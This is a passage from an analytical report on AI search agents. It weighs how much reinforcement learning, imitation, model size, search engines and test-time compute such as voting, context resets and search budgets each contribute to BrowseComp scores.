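The SFT gain also can't be credited entirely to the teacher's RL, because the teacher passes on skills from its pretraining and its own imitation data as well. Developers also discard recordings with wrong answers, which improves the data without any RL. Separating these effects would require training two copies of a student on the same questions, one with recordings from an agent before its RL and the other with recordings from the same agent afterwards. None of these teams did that.

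The LiteResearcher results show that copying the teacher transferred only part of its ability. On BrowseComp, the teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 43.4%, and the student scored 9.5% after SFT. The student got much closer on GAIA, scoring 55.6% to the teacher's 70.9%. RL then raised its GAIA score to 71.3%, which Qu and colleagues cite as evidence that the student's ability comes more from RL than from its teacher. But its lead on GAIA is less than one question, and on BrowseComp it stayed far below the teacher's score. The student has an eighth as many parameters, so it may lack the capacity to match the teacher.

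These small agents learned partly by copying stronger ones, but OpenAI probably had none to copy at the start of 2025, because nobody had published a search agent as good as deep research. It could have used recordings made by people or the best attempts of its own models instead. The lack of a stronger agent makes it more likely that RL accounted for a larger share of the improvement at OpenAI than in the open experiments, though OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this.

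### New ability or better reliability

RL could raise a BrowseComp score by enabling a model to solve questions it could never solve before, or by making it more consistent on questions it already solved occasionally. Both raise pass@1, but if RL only improves consistency, the earlier stages of training determine which questions the model can solve, and the base model deserves the credit for that rather than RL.

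In 2025, Yue and colleagues proposed that RL mostly improves consistency. They tested models before and after RL on problems in areas including mathematics and programming, and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On this view, RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and may make it lose some rare ones.

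Li and colleagues tested WebSailor-V2 for the same pattern, allowing up to three attempts per question. On GAIA and another relatively easy benchmark, pass@1 rose substantially and pass@3 hardly changed, which is consistent with Yue's argument. On BrowseComp, both rose together. Li and colleagues take this to mean that RL "is genuinely expanding" what the model can do on hard questions.

Three attempts are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of solving each question in a certain set, and that RL raises this to 30%:

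| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before RL) | 5% | 14% | 99.4% |
| 30% (after RL) | 30% | 66% | almost 100% |

Both pass@1 and pass@3 rise sharply, as they did on BrowseComp, but only pass@100 shows that the model could already solve all of the questions. Li and colleagues note that pass@3 may not capture the limits of the model's ability. Measuring pass@100 would be a better test, and it would not be prohibitively expensive. At 15 searches per attempt and $1 per thousand searches, 100 attempts at every BrowseComp question would cost about $1,900 in search fees for each version of the model, plus the cost of opening pages and running the model.

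In Qu and colleagues' training records from 2026, LiteResearcher often got stuck after SFT, repeating the same search or reopening the same page until it ran out of room. About 28% of its attempts reached the length limit. Over 420 steps of RL, this share fell to about 2%, the average attempt shrank from about 18,000 tokens to 12,000, and the average reward rose from 0.42 to 0.70. Rewarding correct answers was enough to reduce the repetition, without any instruction to avoid it.

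As a rough estimate from these numbers, about half of the improvement came from getting stuck less often. If attempts that reached the limit always failed, the model got 0.42/0.72, or about 58%, of its other attempts right at the start, and 0.70/0.98, or about 71%, at the end. If it had learned only to finish its attempts, the reward would have risen from 0.42 to about 0.58 × 0.98 ≈ 0.57, which is roughly half of the actual increase. The other half would be from better searching. This estimate probably overstates the effect of finishing more attempts, because the model is more likely to get stuck on hard questions, which it might have failed anyway.

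In long searches, a gain in reliability, such as breaking out of a loop, can be hard to distinguish from a gain in ability. Suppose a search needs 50 good decisions in a row and the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. It succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so even pass@100 is close to zero. If RL raises the rate to 95% per decision, the model succeeds in about 8% of attempts, and pass@100 is nearly 100%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a question that was practically out of reach. Real searches are more forgiving because an agent can backtrack, but this effect is still a reason to expect RL to extend what a model can do more on BrowseComp than on short mathematics problems.

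The two teams also report different trends in entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are. A model that loses variety may do worse when it gets many attempts, as in Yue's results. Li and colleagues note that entropy often falls when models are trained on mathematics, but they found that WebSailor-V2's stayed high throughout RL. They suspect that the live web's changing results keep the model from settling into fixed habits. LiteResearcher was trained on a fixed local collection of pages, and its entropy fell steadily within each stage. This fits Li's explanation, though the two agents differ in many other ways.

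### How the gains compare with the launch gap

Deep research scored 49.6 points more than GPT-4o with browsing. The largest gain from RL in these experiments is 12.3 points, about a quarter of that. Points are not equally hard to gain at every level, so it is worth making the same comparison in odds, p/(1 − p):

| Change | Scores | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing to deep research | 1.9% to 51.5% | 55 |
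| LiteResearcher, SFT and RL together | 1.8% to 20.3% | 14 |
| LiteResearcher, SFT | 1.8% to 9.5% | 5.7 |
| LiteResearcher, RL | 9.5% to 20.3% | 2.4 |
| DeepMiner, RL | 21.2% to 33.5% | 1.9 |
| WebSailor-V2, RL | 24.4% to 35.3% | 1.7 |
| OffSeeker, DPO | 10.6% to 12.8% | 1.2 |

On this scale, too, no single RL stage produces a gain close to the launch gap. LiteResearcher's full search training, including imitation, produces a gain equal to a good part of that gap. Comparing the gap with full training is probably fairer, because OpenAI may not have divided its training into the same two stages. If OpenAI relied less on imitation, its RL would have had to teach the model much of what the open agents learned from recordings.

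The 50-point launch gap also includes the difference between a chat model and a reasoning model, whereas the models in the open experiments could all reason from the start. The experiments therefore don't support attributing the whole gap to search training. They show that RL can add ten points or more to an agent that has already learned to search by imitation, but sometimes adds almost nothing.

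Experiments on small open models can't show how much RL added at OpenAI. OpenAI had the resources to train for much longer. WebLeaper's developers ran out of web access while the reward was still rising, and LiteResearcher kept improving when its developers moved it to harder questions. OpenAI also started from a much stronger model, which would solve more of the hard training questions by itself and so might learn more from RL. But that model might already have searched quite well before any browsing training, which would leave less for RL to add. None of the open experiments used a model that strong, so they can't show which effect was larger.

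Glasseek offers the best opportunity for a more decisive experiment. In 2026, Pang and colleagues released its data, model weights, question-writing software, test harness, and code for SFT and RL. Their nine-billion-parameter agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp with known sources of leaked answers blocked, ten points more than deep research did at launch. Its training included RL, so the score doesn't show what SFT alone could achieve. But other researchers can now leave out the RL stage, repeat it to see how much the result varies, or replace the SFT recordings with those of a different teacher.

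## Comparisons of models that use the same search tools

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish tests of their large models before and after search training, but outsiders can give all of these models the same search engine and measure how much their scores still differ. BrowseComp-Plus, by Chen and colleagues, makes this possible by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

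### Building the collection

BrowseComp consists only of questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues first had to find the evidence. They gave o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. o3 provided no evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't download all of the pages. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue, and if something was missing they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents each.

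The collection also needs pages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. To get these, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. For the invented question about *The Tin Orchard*, the misleading pages would be about other footballers who wrote music and other towns under reservoirs. The full collection has 100,195 documents.

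Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. Chen and colleagues tested two main search engines. BM25 ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, with more weight on rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into vectors, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can match "ship's radio operator" to an obituary that mentions only a "wireless officer", which BM25 would probably miss.

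The test is easier than searching the live web, because the collection is small and always contains the evidence. o3 and GPT-5 score 14 and 15 points higher on it than on BrowseComp. Using o3 to gather the evidence may also have favoured o3 and similar models, since questions were left out if o3 couldn't find evidence for them.

To check whether the small size of the collection distorts the results, Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million other web pages. The scores changed by one to three points, but the researchers ran this check only on the two weakest agents, which search once or twice per question. *CORE* (2026), a later study of search agents, describes a version of the test that uses an independently built web corpus of 400 billion tokens.

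### Scores by model and search engine

GPT-5, o3 and the two gpt-oss models (OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models) ran at high reasoning effort. "Evidence found" is the share of the supporting documents that an agent retrieved during its search.

| Model | Score, BM25 | Score, embedding | Searches, BM25 | Searches, embedding | Evidence found, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 | 79.0% |
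| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 | 36.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 21.1% | 34.6% | 26.9 | 23.9 | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 | 9.8 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 | 35.3% |
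| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.8% |

With 830 questions, the sampling error on a score is up to 1.7 points, so the ranking of models that scored between 33% and 37% means little.

The better search engine raised most models' scores by 14 to 22 points, while reinforcement learning added at most 12.3 points in the open training experiments. When two developers test their agents with different search engines, the engines alone could therefore explain the difference in scores.

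GPT-4.1 is a chat model without reasoning training, so it is the closest match here for GPT-4o in the launch scores. o3 scored 28 points higher than GPT-4.1 when both used the embedding engine and 35 points higher when both used BM25. Its odds of answering correctly were about three times GPT-4.1's with the embedding engine and about six times with BM25. At launch, deep research's odds were 55 times those of GPT-4o with browsing. The two comparisons involve different models and questions, and the trainers had filtered the original questions against GPT-4o, so they don't show exactly how much of the launch gap came from tools. But a chat model with a good search engine can do much better than GPT-4o's 1.9% suggests.

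Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's published BrowseComp score of 12.2% is about a quarter of o3's. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scores more than half as much as o3 with the embedding engine, but less than a third as much with BM25. A weak search engine hurts a model more if the model stops searching early.

### Persistence, queries and reading

An agent can fail a question because it stops searching too soon, because its queries don't find the right pages, or because it misreads the pages it finds. BrowseComp-Plus lets researchers estimate how much each cause matters.

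Differences in how well the models read documents matter least. When given all the supporting documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 93.5%. Qwen3-32B failed 50 questions because their documents didn't fit in its context window. It answered about 89% of the other 780 correctly, within five points of GPT-4.1's overall score. When the two models had to search for the documents themselves, the gap was 25 points.

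Models score lower when they have to search than when they are given the documents, partly because the search tool shows only the start of each page. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contains it. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B's score rose by only 1.3 points, because it opened a document on about one question in four.

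To compare persistence with the quality of queries, suppose that each search has the same chance q of finding any given supporting document. After n searches, the share of the evidence found would be

R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With the embedding engine, this gives a q of 5.2% for GPT-4.1 and 5.4% for o3. On this estimate, GPT-4.1's searches were about as productive as o3's, but it made only nine, compared with 24 for o3. If GPT-4.1 had made 24 equally productive searches, it would have found about 72% of the evidence, almost as much as o3 did.

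With BM25, o3's searches were nearly twice as productive as GPT-4.1's (3.2% against 1.7%). If GPT-4.1 had searched as many times as o3, it would have found about 36% of the evidence instead of 16%, while o3 found 57%. Making more searches therefore accounts for about half of the gap, and better queries for the rest. The wording of queries matters with BM25 because a keyword engine finds a page only if the agent guesses words that are on it.

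These estimates probably overstate the role of persistence. An agent finds the easy documents first, so if GPT-4.1 had kept searching, its later searches would likely have found less than its early ones. o3's average of 5.4% over 24 searches is therefore more impressive than GPT-4.1's average of 5.2% over nine.

A model can search as often as another, or more often, and still score much lower. gpt-oss-20B made as many searches as o3 with the same engine, but it found only half of the evidence and scored 29 points lower. *SAGE* (2026), a study of research agents that used their own web search, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 on short questions but scored well below it.

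Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model, but it usually searched once and then answered, even though the prompt told it to use the tool. Its stated confidence was also far from its accuracy, with a calibration error of about 60 percentage points. Confidence in its first answer may explain why it stopped searching so early. GPT-4.1 scored more than three times as high without any reasoning training, so such training alone evidently doesn't make a model search persistently.

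### An agent trained by reinforcement learning that barely searches

Search-R1 scored only 3.86% with BM25, even though it had been trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. *Search-R1* (2025) introduced the method and trained Qwen2.5 models on two older question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An attempt earned a reward if its answer matched the reference exactly.

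On questions of this kind, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.1% over seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for a model of the same size that received the results of a single search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the size that Chen and colleagues tested.

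On BrowseComp-Plus, Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question because of how it was originally trained. Each training attempt allowed four actions, including giving the answer, so an attempt could earn a reward only if it made at most three searches. The training questions also required few searches, rarely more than one for Natural Questions and about two for HotpotQA. The agent therefore had no chance to learn to persist through 20 failed searches.

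With the embedding engine, Search-R1 answered 86 of the 830 questions correctly, the same number as Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning added nothing, because Search-R1 started from an older model, Qwen2.5, which Chen and colleagues didn't test, and it used the prompt from its own training. *CAFE* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BrowseComp-Plus and found that GRPO raised its exact-match score only from 5.3% to 6.8%.

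The choice of training questions also mattered when Li and colleagues compared two agents that used the same ReAct loop. WebDancer-32B, an earlier Alibaba agent, was trained on recorded searches, more than half of which needed only two tool calls. It scored 2.5% on BrowseComp. WebSailor-7B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters but was trained on much harder questions, scored 6.7%.

The starting model can matter just as much. Jin and colleagues gave the same GRPO training to Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model with seven billion parameters, and to a reasoning model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The base model averaged 42.0% over the seven question sets and the reasoning model 10.0%. Jin and colleagues attribute the low score to the reasoning model's trouble following instructions. Early in training, it rarely called the search engine in the correct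 format, so it had few successful searches to learn from. The reasoning model reached 34.4% when trained with PPO, the older algorithm.

The popular claim that reinforcement learning on search produces a good web researcher is therefore more defensible when limited to questions that require long searches and models that can already complete some of them. It doesn't hold for every model and set of tasks.

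### Small search-trained models against very large ones

The other half of the claim is that base-model scale matters little. If scale were the main factor, very large models should do better than small ones, even if the small ones have more search training. They often don't:

| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 670 billion | 30.0% |
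| LiteResearcher | 4 billion | 20.3% (400 questions) |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | 8 billion | 31.1% |
| WebSailor-V2 | 30 billion | 35.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.5 billion | 43.4% |

LiteResearcher scores higher than Kimi K2 with about 1/250 of the parameters, and the smallest MiroThinker matches DeepSeek-V3.1 with about 1/80.

However, these scores are pooled from different harnesses, so only the large differences mean much. The figure for Kimi K2 also appears on Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Task Completion on BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published results. *MiroThinker* (2025), a paper by the MiroMind Team, lists only 7.4% for the September 2025 version of the same model. A newer version is unlikely to be half as good at searching, so the gap probably comes mostly from the set-up.

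The MiroMind Team lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 among models whose developers trained them to use tools, typically including search, so these two aren't examples of scale without search training either. Their developers haven't published enough to show how much of that training involved long web searches.

Like LiteResearcher, which learned from a teacher model, MiroThinker learned partly from large models. The MiroMind Team trained it on recorded searches by DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss and other leading models.

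Comparing successive versions of one large model avoids some of these problems because the size stays the same, so more parameters can't explain a gain. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI built on Kimi K2, scored 60.2%, 46 points more than the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4%, 21 points more than V3.1. But each new version combined several kinds of further training, and the harness may have changed too, so it isn't possible to say how much of either gain came from reinforcement learning on search.

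### Model size within one recipe

The best way to isolate the effect of model size is to train models of different sizes with the same method and test them in the same harness. Li and colleagues did this with WebSailor, and the MiroMind Team did it with MiroThinker v1.0. The two gpt-oss models are a third case, though OpenAI hasn't published the full details of their training. The last column compares the largest model with the smallest.

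| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor, BrowseComp | 7B: 6.7% | 32B: 10.5% | 72B: 12.0% | 1.9 |
| MiroThinker v1.0, BrowseComp | 8B: 31.1% | 30B: 41.2% | 72B: 47.1% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, BrowseComp-Plus, embedding | 20B: 34.6% | – | 120B: 42.9% | 1.4 |

(B stands for billion parameters. Each row has its own harness, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

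Larger models did better in every comparison. In both WebSailor and MiroThinker, a nine- or tenfold increase in parameters roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. A single stage of reinforcement learning raised the odds by about as much in the more successful training experiments. Both effects are far smaller than the 55-fold difference in odds between the launch scores.

If the odds of a correct answer kept rising with size as they did between WebSailor's 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions, a model trained with the same recipe would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match deep research's 51.5%. Including the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 3.3%, makes the trend steeper and lowers the estimate to about 8 trillion. These extrapolations are too rough to be serious forecasts, but both figures are far beyond the size of the open models in these comparisons. MiroThinker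 came within five points of deep research with 72 billion parameters.

WebSailor's results may understate how much a larger model helps. Li and colleagues trained only on recorded searches of up to 32,000 tokens and stopped the reinforcement learning after 50 steps. Many of the agent's failures came from running out of context, a problem that a larger model can't fix. The model with 72 billion parameters also answered only about 19 more questions correctly than the one with 32 billion, a difference little larger than the sampling error.

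MiroThinker had much higher limits, with up to 600 tool calls and a context of 256,000 tokens. Its scores are averages over three runs, which varied by one or two points. The MiroMind Team built the three versions from different starting models, using both Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3. Qwen3 has no 72-billion-parameter version, so the largest MiroThinker presumably comes from Qwen2.5. If so, it started from a weaker model than the other two, and the comparison understates the effect of size.

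The total number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of how much computation a model does. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses only about three billion parameters per token. If MiroThinker-30B has the same design, it does less computation per token than the 8-billion-parameter version, yet it scores ten points higher. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that a newer model, which also uses three billion parameters per token, beats GPT-5 on GAIA and BrowseComp-ZH.

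Jin and colleagues found that larger models also learned more from Search-R1's training, but with diminishing returns. They suggest that a search agent depends less on facts stored in its parameters because it can look them up. This seems plausible for simple questions, though on BrowseComp stored knowledge can help an agent guess which candidate to check first. Some of a large model's correct answers may come from memory. Researchers have tested this by removing the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus.

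Agents that share a search engine can still differ in other parts of the harness. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), which tests agents on a multilingual version of BrowseComp-Plus, needed a different tool-call format for Tongyi DeepResearch than for the other agents. A specialised agent can score lower in a harness it wasn't trained with, while a general model may adapt more easily.

None of these comparisons varies the pretraining data or computation separately from the number of parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about twice as much text as it used for Qwen2.5. WebSailor-V2-30B scored 35.3%, while the first WebSailor-32B, which is almost the same size, scored 10.5%. But the newer agent had better search training and started from a Qwen3 model that could already reason at length. Training a Qwen2.5 model of the same size with WebSailor-V2's search methods would show how much of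 the about 25-point difference came from the starting model.

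## Experiments that vary compute and tools at answering time

The same trained model can get very different BrowseComp scores depending on how long it may search, how many attempts it makes and which search engine it uses. In an early example, Allabadi and colleagues report that OpenAI's deep research agent scored from about 10% to 51.5% as it was given more computation. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9%, so deep research led by about eight points with little computation and by about 50 when it could work for longer.

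The two gains are closer in size when measured in odds rather than percentage points. Going from 1.9% to 10% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 5.7, and going from 10% to 51.5% multiplies them by 9.6.

### Why repeated attempts pay

Several attempts at a question are easier to combine when the answers are short, because a program can count how often each answer comes up, which it can't do with long reports. On GAIA, where answers are also short, taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised deep research's average score by about five points.

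Suppose that an agent tries the invented question about *The Tin Orchard* five times and has a 40% chance of being right each time. Its wrong answers are all different, because many novels fit one or two of the clues. The most common answer wins, and if no answer occurs twice, the program picks one at random. The right answer then wins whenever it occurs at least twice, which has a probability of

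1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 66.3%.

The correct answer occurs exactly once in another 25.9% of cases and wins the vote in a fifth of those, which adds 5.2 percentage points. Voting raises the agent's accuracy from 40% to about 71%.

If every wrong attempt gives the same wrong novel, the right answer needs at least three of the five votes, and its chance of winning falls to about 32%, worse than a single attempt. Voting helps only when the wrong answers differ from one another, so it could fail if a second novel fits most of the clues.

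Reliably checking each answer would do better than voting, because at least one of the five attempts is right 92% of the time. BrowseComp's questions suit checking because confirming a candidate answer takes only a few lookups. But no method of choosing among attempts can help with a question the agent never answers correctly, and deep research failed some questions in all 64 attempts.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model, describes an even simpler rule. The company ran several attempts in parallel and kept the one with the fewest steps. This probably works because agents stop when they find a convincing answer and keep searching when they don't.

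### Searching past the context window

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and a little over 20% of BrowseComp questions needed more than that. The model scored 51.4% without context management and 67.6% with it, a difference of about 205 questions.

DeepSeek compared three methods that start when a search has filled 80% of the context window. One summarises the search so far and continues from the summary. Another deletes the oldest 75% of the tool calls. The third, Discard-all, deletes every tool call and starts over. Summaries raised the score to 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps per question. Discard-all scored 67.6%, about the same as running attempts in parallel, but took far fewer steps.

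*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper about a medical search agent, offers an explanation for why discarding the whole context ("discard-all") works better than keeping a summary. An agent that fills its context has often chosen a poor plan early on and kept adding to it. A summary may well preserve that plan, whereas a fresh start lets the agent choose a different one. Discard-all raised the medical agent's BrowseComp score by 10.6 points, to 57.6%.

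A simple model shows how much restarting could add. Let *a* be the chance that a search ends in a correct answer and *c* the chance that it runs out of room. If the agent starts again whenever it runs out, its chance of a correct answer is

a + ca + c²a + … = a / (1 − c).

With *a* at 51.4%, reaching 67.6% requires *c* to be about 24%, which is close to DeepSeek's figure for searches that exceeded the window. This estimate assumes that all questions are equally hard, but hard questions probably fill the window more often, so the true share of restarts was likely higher. On this account, Discard-all gives the agent more attempts at the questions where it filled the window, but doesn't make it better at searching.

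Context management also changes how open models rank. DeepSeek's comparison marks Kimi K2 Thinking's 60.2% as a score achieved with context management. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores nine points lower than that without context management and seven points higher with it.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a later model from Z.AI, describes a harness that combines these methods. It keeps only the most recent tool results and discards everything if the context still grows too long. With this harness, the model scored 75.9% on BrowseComp and did better than with Discard-all alone at every compute budget tested. The report also warns that BrowseComp scores depend on which model grades the answers and on the grading prompt.

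The gains seem to shrink on harder questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026), which introduces a more difficult search benchmark, combined Discard-all with a check that a candidate answer met every condition in the question. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%, on the new benchmark.

The size of the gain also depends on how tight the limit was to begin with. Tang and colleagues took the sliding window they had designed for DeepMiner, which hides old search results but keeps the model's own notes, and tried it on gpt-oss-120B without any further training:

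| Context limit | No management | Summaries | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 9.0% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| 64,000 tokens | 23.7% | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 30.3% | 31.6% | 33.3% |

Tool results are typically five to ten times as long as what the model writes, so an agent limited to 32,000 tokens normally runs out of room after 10 to 15 turns. With the window, it can take nearly 100. The window added 24 points at the smallest limit, twice as much as reinforcement learning (RL) added to DeepMiner, and three points at the largest.

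An agent can also learn to manage its own context. In *LongSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to edit its record of the search at every step. It can leave the record alone, summarise any stretch of it, keep an exact quotation, delete a step, or go back to an earlier point with a note on why the later steps failed. If none of the four film composers in the invented example was the right one, the agent could replace those searches with one sentence ruling them out. The model's context stayed below 15,000 tokens even after 300 steps.

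LongSeeker scored 61.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, with a sampling error of about 3.4 points. That is ten points above deep research's launch score, though LongSeeker used a fairly small model trained on search with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and not RL. The harness also used Discard-all for up to five rounds, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of editing. The model's training also relied indirectly on RL, because the 10,000 recorded searches came from DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek had spent more than 10% of that model's pretraining cost on its RL.

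A better-controlled comparison in the same paper used DeepSeek-V3.2 for every method. With the same number of steps, editing scored higher than both summaries and Discard-all.

### One agent or several

Another way to spend more computation is to have several copies of a model work on one question. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic tested more arrangements with Opus 4.8:

| Model | Set-up | Token limits | Score |
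|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | one agent | 10 million | 83.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | coordinator with subagents | 1 million for the coordinator; a 200,000-token context for each subagent | 86.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | one agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | team of five | 5 million (1 million each) | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | coordinator with subagents | none for the coordinator; a 200,000-token context for each subagent | 88.5% |

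The coordinator can only divide the work among subagents and wait for their results; it can't search. For *The Tin Orchard*, it might send one subagent to look for the composer and another to list flooded towns, then compare what they find.

Teams of agents answered about 36 more questions correctly than a single agent with Opus 4.6, and about 53 more with Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.8, this reduced errors by about a quarter. Some of the gain probably comes from extra computation, since the teams used more tokens. But raising the single agent's token limit might not have achieved the same gain, because on most questions Opus 4.6 did not use all its allowed tokens.

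All members of the team of five can search, and they send each other messages. The team answered only 14 more questions correctly than the single agent, a difference about the size of the sampling error, but it took a fifth of the time. It saved no time on the easiest questions, but was typically about three times as fast on those that earlier Claude models had failed more than half the time.

### Search budgets and search providers

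*BrowseComp search results on OpenRouter* (2026) varies both the search engine and the length of the search. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, ran four models in August 2026 and limited them to 1, 5 or 25 search turns. The models could send more than one query in a turn, but they saw only excerpts from the search results and couldn't open pages or run code.

| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
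|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 43.7% | 60.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 41.8% | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
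| GPT-5.6 Luna | Parallel | 23.7% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Exa | 33.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Perplexity | – | – | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Exa | – | – | 67.4% |

Runs of the ten best configurations used between 99 and 1,241 questions, so some scores have a sampling error of about four points, and two scores may come from different sets of questions.

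Even so, the effect of the search budget is far larger than the noise. Going from 1 turn to 25 added 31 to 56 points, depending on the model and provider. With Perplexity, the extra turns multiplied Opus 5's odds of a correct answer by 14.5, about the same factor as LiteResearcher gained from its entire search training. The choice of provider had a smaller effect, 5 to 18 points with 25 turns.

Which model scores higher also depends on the turn budget. With the same search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10 to 17 points higher than Opus 5 when both had one turn, but four to eight points lower when both had 25. Any claim that one model searches better than another should therefore include the budget.

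OpenRouter also tried a single search using the question itself as the query, before the model had written anything. Opus 5 scored 11% to 12% this way, though at a lower reasoning effort than in the other runs. It scored 29% to 36% when it had a single turn in which to write its own queries.

GPT-5.4's scores vary in the same way. OpenAI reports 82.7% at the highest reasoning effort, but the model scored 72.1% in a harness shared by several models. The 10.6-point difference is about as large as the better gains from RL in the open training experiments, and it could come from the tools, the effort setting, the limits or the treatment of leaked answers. GPT-5.4 scored much lower in Parallel's own test, which allowed at most 25 searches and page visits. That cap is probably not the only reason, since Sol reached 78% with Parallel's search engine and 25 turns.

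Search budgets can also distort measurements of progress. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limits in other agent tests changed both how capable the best models seemed and how fast they appeared to be improving. If older models were tested with short limits and newer ones with long limits, the change in limits would look like a jump in ability.

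### Ord's argument

These results fit a more general argument about reasoning models by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he argues that most of what developers gained from RL came from spending more computation on each answer. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumes was its starting point.

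He plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the length of its output and read off how well it would do with outputs as short as the earlier model's. The difference between the two models at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of Sonnet 3.7's improvement comes from longer outputs.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
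| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

(The first and last are mathematics tests, and the second has hard science questions.)

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. On the first test, outputs were up to 30 times as long as the earlier model's.

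This evidence comes from only one pair of models and three tests without web search, but the same method gives a similar result for BrowseComp. Deep research's lead over GPT-4o was about eight points with little computation and almost 50 with a lot, so about 84% of the gain came from longer attempts. This figure is rough because the two systems also differ in their tools and probably their base models, and deep research may have used more computation than GPT-4o even at its lowest setting.

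The trouble is that the split depends on which change one counts first. Let S(model, budget) be a score. Ord's method divides the total gain into

[S(trained, small) − S(untrained, small)] + [S(trained, large) − S(trained, small)],

where the first part goes to training and the second to computation. One could just as well write

[S(untrained, large) − S(untrained, small)] + [S(trained, large) − S(untrained, large)],

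where the first part goes to computation and the second to training. The two agree only if a large budget helps an untrained model as much as a trained one.

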